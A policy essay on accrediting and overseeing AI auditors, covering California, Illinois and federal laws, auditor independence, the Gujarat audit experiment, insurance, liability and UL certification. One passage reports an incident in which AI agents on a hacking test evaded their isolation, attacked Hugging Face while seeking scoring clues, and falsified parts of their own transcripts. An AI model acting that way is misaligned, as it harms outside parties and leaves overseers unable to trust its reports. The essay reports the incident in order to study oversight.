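A government can also do the tests itself, which avoids the problem of admitting private assessors. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, names CAISI and licensed private auditors as two strong options for checking frontier models before release. Under the first option, CAISI would hold back models with unacceptable risks and let the others through.

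A government institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, and it can use classified information about threats such as biological weapons. Companies would also find it hard to replace the institute with a more lenient tester. However, it has to recruit people who could earn far more at AI companies, and it answers to politicians who may want a model released quickly or may dislike the company that made it.

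Secrecy is another difficulty. In early August 2026 the Trump administration finished a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Center, a think tank usually close to the Democrats, considers the framework voluntary in name only. If that is right, companies have to pass a test that outsiders can't read or judge. A government institute could avoid this problem by publishing its criteria and keeping only the dangerous details secret.

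A later White House accord provides for independent assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) says the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the answer were accreditation. The question still needs an answer, because a government that leaves testing to private firms has to decide which firms are qualified to do it.

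CAISI is also the wrong place to send Veldkamp. It concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks, so it has little reason to spend a month on how a hospital ranks nurses, and there are thousands of products like Veldkamp's. Government testing makes most sense for a handful of very capable models. Routine products need many assessors, so someone has to oversee the assessors.

### Which American laws amount to accreditation

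California, Illinois and Virginia passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Congress is considering a more ambitious bill. An arrangement amounts to accreditation if someone tests an assessor's competence and impartiality before approving it, keeps checking afterward, and can withdraw the approval.

| Law | Who admits an assessor | On what test | Who can remove it | Must anyone use it? | Accreditation in substance? |
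|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The agency | No | It could be, depending on the criteria |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency | A completed filing and a fee | The agency, with the accountancy board investigating accountants | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029, but the law makes no developer hire one | No, it is registration with rules of conduct |
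| Illinois SB 315 | In practice, the developer | Independence and accepted auditing standards | In practice, the developer | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | None yet | Nobody yet | No | No, it orders a study |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Department of Commerce | An adequate assessment plan and independence from the AI industry | The department | Yes, very large frontier developers | Yes, in the form of a licence |

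### California's two lists

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers designation and AB 1405 covers registration, and an assessor could be on one list, both or neither.

SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write application requirements, criteria for designation, and a procedure for suspending or ending a designation. The Act sets no date for the first designation. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Grounds to consider for suspension include misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

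These are mostly the qualities that accreditation bodies look for. But the Act doesn't require the agency to visit an applicant's office or watch its staff at work, and after designation it requires only a yearly report from the IVO. If the agency judged applicants on paperwork alone, SB 813 would produce a selective register. The agency could avoid this with little extra work by accepting accreditation under ISO standards as part of the evidence, since the Act already calls for it to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable.

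The Act also leaves the choice of measures largely to the assessor. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether to designate it. Two IVOs could therefore follow the plans they submitted, test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions. An earlier version of the bill would have reduced this problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis, describes a seven-member state commission that would have published two levels of standards, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for safety. The enacted text has neither the commission nor the two levels.

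SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. It also requires the agency to state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system or model. That disclaimer doesn't cover the assessors, because designating an assessor means the state has judged that it has shown expertise. A developer could truthfully advertise that "a California-designated organisation" had verified its model, and many readers would take this to mean that California had approved the model.

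A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or to have an audit to cite in a lawsuit. An audit under the Act's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state to be registered, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor files its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and an operating procedure that names its standards and gives the basis for any claims about accuracy. It pays a yearly fee and gets a number that it must show in its advertising. The agency must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement of the auditor.

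None of this tests competence, and an auditor with no accreditations can leave that line empty and still register. The law does require registered auditors to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and to assign teams with the necessary knowledge. The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, and it can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. California would therefore learn that an auditor was incompetent mainly from complaints, but the client, who knows the audit best, may have little reason to complain about a lenient one.

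Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards count as meeting the law's rules on reports, independence and competence. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids double regulation, but the board may have nobody who can tell whether an age-bias test was sound.

The definition of a covered audit includes only audits of controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". If Norcert audited a Californian company only against ISO/IEC 42001, it would probably not need to register. If the same company asked Norcert to check records that California requires it to keep, Norcert would need to register. An evaluator that tests whether a model can write malicious code is a harder case, because it would depend on whether the test is part of checking a legal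 duty. The agency can make regulations and should settle this before 2029.

AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each fault. But Norcert's accreditation bars it from advising clients on managing AI, so it would have to keep these suggestions general.

The fee may keep small firms out. The California Legislature's *AB 1405*, a Senate analysis from August 2025, put the cost of running an earlier version of the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full estimate, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. BSI could afford that, but a university laboratory probably couldn't. The final scheme may cost less, and the legislature could pay for part of it.

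### Illinois requires an audit first

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law in early July 2026 and is the first US state law to make frontier developers hire outside auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and an independent third party must audit their compliance every year. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley sees a shift from asking developers to describe their precautions to having someone verify them.

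The auditor must be an independent third party that works "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's summary of the Act mentions no licence, register, accreditation or list of approved firms. A developer could therefore choose an accounting firm, a certification body such as BSI or a nonprofit such as METR, as long as the auditor met those conditions. The developer should still check its choice against the wording of the statute.

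There are no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column for accountants, says the statute describes "a profession that does not exist". That is slightly overstated, since METR and others already do related work. But as the committee describes the Act, no official approves auditors, so in practice the developer decides who is good enough.

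The Act provides some checks, but only after the audit. The auditor must name the people who did the work, explain the method, describe any serious departures from the law and sign the result. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary. An official who read the report would have a fair chance of noticing if the developer had hired a weak auditor.

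Illinois's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's designation criteria are due by the same date, so developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors before California has designated anyone.

Virginia's HB 797 only directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs by a new or existing agency and to recommend legislation. In its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the California laws, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. If they pass one that requires testing IVOs' competence before licensing them, Virginia could have the first state system that clearly amounts to accreditation.

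### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under it, CAISI would have licensed IVOs, set their qualifications and disciplined them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes Illinois's audit duty as the draft's closest parallel in state law. In July the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which assigns the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

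The revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has two kinds of outside assessment. A large frontier developer needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor must have demonstrated competence but doesn't need a licence. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. The IVO must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

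An auditor can establish from records that a company ran the tests it promised. Judging whether those tests are adequate takes much more expertise, so it makes sense to require a licence for that assessment.

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An official who read this requirement literally might license nobody, because it may be impossible to meet. METR's reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment, and an outside assessor can't ensure a result that nobody knows how to measure.

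The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the government first licenses an IVO with capacity for a client. Developers therefore can't be required to hire an IVO before one exists, whereas biometric providers in the EU may need a notified body before there is one. But the duty would never begin if the government licensed nobody, and licensing just one small firm would start the one-year period for every very large developer at once.

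The rules on losing a licence are also unusual. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. An ordinary accreditation body judges how an assessor works, and one bad outcome needn't end the accreditation. The stricter rule gives IVOs a strong reason to look hard for faults, but also a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, which could make the important ones hard to pick out.

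Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article in favour of the bill, supports its division of labour: Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards into law, specialists would do the assessing, and the Department of Commerce would set the licensing criteria. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that the bill hadn't advanced as of 10 September. If it passed, it would override state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers in areas such as frontier auditing, possibly including Illinois's audit requirements.

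Anthropic has supported more than one approach to overseeing evaluators. The framework it published in June 2026 would require independent evaluation and suggested "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators". In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating, which would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

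There is a reasonable case for not requiring licences at first. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and a slow or badly designed licensing process could keep them out. Licensing also lets the government punish an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. But without it, each developer, including Anthropic, picks its own evaluator, and nobody has to confirm that the evaluator is competent. A provisional licence for organisations with published work in the field, followed by a full assessment within two years, would address most of the concern about delay. The government could still retaliate, so an evaluator should be able to appeal to a court.

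### Is a register premature?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, a Chamber representative told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors, and that a register without them would "breed distrust". In a letter with three technology associations, the Chamber also asked for professional certification, a duty of confidentiality and real consequences for misconduct. The software association BSA told MLex that standards are still developing nationally and internationally, and that California should build on them.

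The testimony concerned an earlier version of the bill, but much of the objection still applies. A state-issued number looks like a mark of quality, and under AB 1405 a poor auditor can get one as easily as a good one. Auditors will put the number in their advertisements, but people who see it there may not see the disclaimer on the agency's website.

Supporters replied that someone has to start, and the head of the Transparency Coalition called the bill a good first step, comparing AI audits to audited financial statements. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that the two California bills together would supply them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the Chamber's letter as support for a framework, because the letter listed what was missing.

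The final dates partly address the objection, since designation criteria are due a year before the ban on unregistered auditors begins. But an auditor can still register in 2029 without meeting any of the SB 813 criteria. The agency could close much of this gap itself, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, including on competence. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards would be largely exempt from these added standards, since the law already treats them as compliant. If the agency applied a basic version of the designation criteria to everyone else on the register, the Chamber's case would be much weaker.

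OpenAI and Anthropic backed both laws, though OpenAI said it would prefer federal requirements. Neither law requires the companies to hire anyone, so their support is weaker evidence than it may seem.

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to SB 813 because Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own approaches, and a developer could face several conflicting sets of best practices. Mutual recognition solves a similar trade problem for accreditation. If each state wrote its own test for assessors, an evaluator might need several designations to do the same work. States could avoid that by accepting one another's designations, but none of the laws enacted so far provides for this.

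CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys the American plans and notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. CDT has set out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

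The new laws can be criticised on each count. Illinois's audits and the federal bill focus on catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't help an older nurse whom Veldkamp's software ranked unfairly. California's covered audits check compliance with state law, so they could miss a dangerous practice that the state hasn't yet regulated. A registered auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. A company could then use a favourable report in court and withhold an unfavourable one, unless someone obtained it through the lawsuit.

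Miranda Bogen, who leads CDT's work on AI governance, has argued that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe and that audits should be able to change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Better oversight of assessors can't by itself give audits that power, because a company may still release a model after a competent auditor accurately reports a serious fault.

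### Auditors inside the developer

A California proposal from December 2026 would place auditors inside large AI developers. Frontier companies had already called for something similar, and in September more than 100 people signed an open letter asking all of them to do it, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted each company to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let those organisations say publicly where their conclusions differed.

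An embedded auditor can see decisions while people are still making them, which an auditor who visits once a year can't. But the choice of auditor also matters more, because a careless one could leak a model or give the public false reassurance for years. Under the letter's proposal, companies would choose the independent evaluators themselves. California could instead require them to choose from the IVOs it designates, which would make SB 813's voluntary status mandatory for embedded auditors. For that to work, the agency would have to publish its criteria and designate several organisations before the first auditor started work.

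## Keeping assessors independent and answerable

A law or an accreditation body can decide who may assess AI, but the assessed company usually chooses and pays its own assessor. Veldkamp could get quotes from three accredited certification bodies, ask other companies which one is the least demanding, and hire that one. If it hires Norcert, Norcert's auditors know that Veldkamp can shop around again when the certificate expires. This can affect the result even without a bribe, if auditors give the client the benefit of the doubt each time they are unsure whether a gap in the records counts as a non-conformity.

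Other industries have the same problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so they created a market where it didn't.

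### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier plants since 1996. Each plant hired an auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them.

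Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this market for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average.
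- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

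Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously low readings. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had an incentive to report it honestly.

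Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

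The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay without doing better work. If plants still hired them, auditors who faced checks would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because auditors began reporting higher, more accurate readings when it started. The researchers also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

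They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed price. J-PAL gives no figures on how well the statewide version works.

### How far the result transfers to AI

The experiment relied on plenty of available auditors, a measurement that another team could repeat, and a regulator that punished serious violations. Certification of AI products like Veldkamp's could have the first two. A scheme owner could keep a list of accredited certification bodies, remove any with a conflict of interest, and draw one at random for each applicant. An AI auditor needs time to learn a client's systems, so the assignment should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits.

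To repeat the measurement, another laboratory could run the same version of Veldkamp's software on the same applications and compare the shortlisting ratios. Suppose a lenient report wins Norcert a renewal worth €20,000 in profit, and the scheme repeats the tests behind one report in five. If a repeat test always exposes leniency, the penalty has to exceed €100,000 to make leniency unprofitable. If it does so only half the time, the penalty has to exceed €200,000. Losing its accreditation would cost Norcert far more than that, but a written warning wouldn't.

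An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be harder to check this way. A second auditor could read the same records and honestly reach a different judgement, so a disagreement would be weak evidence that the first auditor was lenient.

A shortage of assessors is the main obstacle for the most capable models. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time evaluators between them for frontier AI. These groups also specialise in different risks, with Apollo Research mainly testing for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so a random draw could easily pick a group without the right expertise.

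Repeat checks are also less reliable in a small field. If only three organisations can assess a frontier developer, they will have to check one another's work, which has the same weakness as peer review among accreditation bodies. The colleges in Gujarat were licensed for a different class of plant and never competed with the auditors they checked. Government testing institutes could do the repeat checks for AI, as long as they didn't also do the original assessments.

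When there are few assessors, each has a more visible reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues point out that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets. For frontier AI, the most useful lesson from Gujarat is probably that someone other than the developer should choose the assessor and set the terms, even if there are only three assessors to choose from.

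### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Some assessors refuse fees from the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it studies. An inquiry it carried out in summer 2026 gives a good idea of how much a company can influence an assessor it doesn't pay.

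In July, OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

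METR arranged the inquiry directly with OpenAI, not on behalf of a regulator, and they reached an agreement on 29 July. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate. They had seven questions to answer, including one OpenAI had asked for. The inquiry excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, earlier incidents during training, and the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

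OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report explicitly notes.

METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It needed them because there were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and AI agents had to do much of the reading. The credits alone were worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimated an entire level 1 audit would cost. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model doing the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself produced more than 100 of the transcripts.

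The credits threaten METR's independence less than the headline figure suggests, because METR spent them on the inquiry and couldn't use them to pay salaries. Its need for future access is a bigger threat. METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. The researchers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few assessors are so frank about this kind of pressure, but readers can't tell which passages it changed.

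METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* had some independence from OpenAI. It includes findings unflattering to OpenAI, such as agents falsifying parts of their own transcripts, and OpenAI twice supplied more data after METR wrote in its drafts that some was missing. A reader commenting on the version on the forum LessWrong therefore went too far in arguing that the work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI controlled the redactions, future access and free credits. But the reader was right that OpenAI could offer or withdraw the terms, and suggested that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently serious incidents.

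OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work a "third-party assessment", which is fair if readers also know who set its limits. The assessment wasn't an audit of OpenAI's safety practices. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

### Rules on fees, jobs and advice

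Lawmakers and standards committees have mostly let clients choose and pay their assessors, while restricting particular abuses. The table compares their rules with two proposals that would change who pays.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813: fees at reasonable market rates that can't depend on the result | A bonus for a favourable report | Hiring a more lenient assessor next time |
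| California AB 1405: no job talks with the client during the audit | Negotiating a salary while judging a future employer | Applying for a job there the day after the audit ends |
| Accreditation standards: no consulting for certification clients | Auditors judging their own advice | Leniency to keep the certification fee |
| A central pool that assigns and pays assessors | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Favouritism by whoever runs the pool |
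| Payment by an insurer | Leniency to please the developer | Neglect of harms that the insurer doesn't cover |

SB 813's fee rule is necessary, but it wouldn't have helped much in Gujarat. The market rate there was too low to pay for an honest audit, and plants didn't need to write a bonus into the contract because they could hire someone else. California's Government Operations Agency should scrutinize suspiciously cheap assessments as closely as expensive ones. ISO/IEC 42006 already does something similar by setting minimum audit times.

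The inquiry at OpenAI would be a useful test case for the agency's criteria. The free credits don't appear to conflict with the fee rule, since nothing suggests that they depended on the findings. Under the Act's text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, the agency must also consider whether an assessor reaches its conclusions free from the assessed party's control. A company that can redact confidential details doesn't necessarily control the conclusions, but it has a lot of influence over which ones are possible if it also chooses the dates and can keep its safeguards out of scope. The agency could require each designated organisation to publish who set the scope and who could remove text.

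An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before it. According to the digests published by CalMatters, the final law bars auditors from seeking, discussing or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bars them from auditing if they have a relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That might still exclude someone who left the client last month, but the agency would have to argue each case.

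There is a decent reason for dropping the 12-month bar. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at a frontier developer, so the bar would exclude some of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a recent employee could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor while someone without those ties leads the audit. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Either rule would have been better than dropping the bar altogether, because an auditor who hopes to work for the client soon has a reason to be lenient.

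The accreditation rules on consulting are stricter than either Californian law, because they bar Norcert from selling Veldkamp any advice on managing AI. But they can't remove Norcert's financial interest in the certification fee. Financial auditors limit that kind of interest by monitoring the share of their income that comes from each client, typically against a benchmark of 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could keep to those figures, because there are so few companies to audit. A firm with four clients paying equal fees gets 25% of its income from each, though it could lower that share by also assessing ordinary products like Veldkamp's.

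### Payment from a pool or an insurer

Paying assessors from a central pool would remove the client's control over the fee. A regulator could run the pool, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. If frontier developers had combined revenue of $50 billion, a levy of only 0.01% would raise $5 million a year, enough for five audits at the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the minimum for level 2. The pool would also have to cover computing, unless the law required developers to provide it. Otherwise, even an assessor whose fee was fully paid could depend on the developer's goodwill for the computing needed to read the transcripts.

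The pool's managers would need rules of their own. If they chose assessors freely, an assessor might try to please them instead, and the managers might want to avoid trouble with the companies that fund the levy. Drawing assessors at random from a long enough list of qualified candidates would reduce this risk.

An insurer that covers a developer's liability for harm has a more direct reason to want the truth, because if it underestimates the risk, it charges too little and loses money. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider insurers natural buyers of assessments. But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay. A policy with a limit of $100 million costs the insurer the same whether an accident does $100 million or $100 billion of damage, so the insurer has little reason to pay for research into the larger accident. It would also give little attention to nurses who never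 learn that software ranked them unfairly, since they are unlikely to sue.

Insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, which leaves them no reason to pay anyone to assess the risk. Some have asked governments for permission to exclude it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly and to require frontier companies that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

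The arrangement has another weakness if the insurer also sells certificates, as AIUC does for AI agents. The insurer has a good reason to certify carefully, because a bad certificate could cost it money in claims. But being strict could lose it a customer for both products, and a young company may feel the effect of a lost sale long before it has to pay a claim.

With few exceptions, Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these payment models work, and they don't recommend one. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. None of the American laws passed so far creates a pool or requires an insurer to pay.

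### What a certificate does in court

Suppose a certified chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice about a medicine, and the patient sues the developer. In many such cases, the patient has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer will want to use its certificate as evidence, and the court will have to decide how much legal weight to give it.

The early version of SB 813 favoured developers. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, private organisations would have certified AI systems, and the law would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. In court, the patient would have had to prove otherwise, although the developer would have held most of the evidence about how it built and tested the chatbot.

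The final Act contains no such presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so a developer can lose despite a good audit. The rule also covers companies that use or modify AI, so a hospital could rely on an audit too. The Act doesn't create liability solely because a company failed to meet one of its standards, so a developer can still win without a good audit.

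Under this rule, a court can examine the assessment behind the certificate. If the assessor tested version 2 in English and the patient used version 3 in Spanish, the certificate should count for very little. The patient's lawyer can also ask who chose the assessor, how long the assessment took and whether an earlier assessor had refused. A critical audit is as relevant as a favourable one, and could help the patient show that the developer knew about the fault.

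That last possibility may discourage some developers from commissioning audits, since SB 813 doesn't require them. This is the best argument for the original presumption, because legal protection would have given companies a strong reason to pay for certification. LegiPlex also mentions the hope that more legal certainty would make businesses more confident about developing AI.

But a liability shield would make the problem of lenient assessors much worse. If a certificate saved a developer an expected $5 million in damages, the developer could spend millions looking for an assessor willing to issue one, and assessors would compete to sell legal protection. According to LegiPlex, critics of the early bill worried that the certifying organisations could become too close to the industry. Injured people who had no part in choosing the assessor would bear the losses from a bad certificate.

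A liability shield would also weaken insurance. If certified developers rarely had to pay damages, their insurers would face few claims and have less reason to pay for accurate assessments. Government contracts would be a safer way for lawmakers to reward certification, because a public hospital or ministry can require a certificate without limiting the damages an injured patient can recover.

### Protecting honest assessors

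The argument for protecting assessors is stronger, because some of them take legal risks by doing their job. To find out whether a chatbot company detects dangerous users, a researcher may have to pose as one, which breaks the company's terms of use. The researcher can't ask for a special account, since the company might treat it differently. The company could then close the researcher's account or sue, even if the researcher reported the fault privately and harmed nobody.

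A safe harbour protects people from such consequences if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided the auditors follow established best practice. A reasonable version might require the tester to avoid harming users, collect no more personal data than necessary, and give the company time to fix a fault before publishing it. Developers can offer this protection in their own terms of service without waiting for a law, but it is less useful to a critic than a statute because the company can withdraw it.

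Protecting assessors from lawsuits by developers is easier to justify than protecting them from lawsuits by injured users. If an assessor tested the medicine chatbot carefully but missed a rare fault, making it pay for every injury could drive competent assessors out of a field that has too few. But an assessor that signed the report without running the tests should be liable, and an injured patient may have no one else to sue if the developer has gone bankrupt. Women who received faulty breast implants in Europe sued the certifier largely because the manufacturer had gone bankrupt.

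Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours that avoid a "liability gap", where nobody has to pay for harm. An early version of SB 813 could have come close to creating such a gap if lawmakers had combined its presumption with broad immunity for the certifying organisations. ISO/IEC 42006 already requires Norcert to carry insurance or an equivalent. A law could require the same of every assessor that wants protection from liability, and withhold that protection from any assessor that knew its report was false or hadn't done the work described in it.

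## What carries over from product safety certification

Engineers began testing electrical products for safety in the 1890s, with support from fire insurers. Product certifiers have since developed ways to check factories, control the use of their certification marks and deal with defects. AI assessors can learn from these methods, and at least as much from cases where the methods failed.

### How Underwriters Laboratories certifies a product

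In 1893 the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago lit its grounds with about 160,000 bulbs, and many of the electrical installations were new and unproven. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected them, and the fair ran without a major electrical fire. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Merrill then opened a testing laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional fire insurers' organisations. He ran its first test on 24 March 1894, and the laboratory grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

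Fire insurers wanted honest test results because they paid when a building burned down. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, just as AI companies usually pay their assessors.

UL published its first standard in 1903, for tin-clad fire doors, and has written more than 1,700 since, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. In 1905 it issued its first label, for a fire extinguisher, and Merrill began regular factory inspections to check that later extinguishers still met the requirements. UL soon extended these inspections to every consumer product it approved, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. A year later Merrill set up a label service for safety products, partly because he had seen how easily companies could sell fire equipment that didn't work. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* reports that more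 than 22 billion products now receive a UL mark each year.

Suppose a company wants to sell a toaster with the UL mark. The process has four parts:

1. The company sends samples, and engineers test them against a written standard. They might jam the lever down and see whether the toaster sets fire to anything nearby.
2. UL records the parts and materials in the samples. Its inspectors visit the factory and compare the toasters on the production line with that record.
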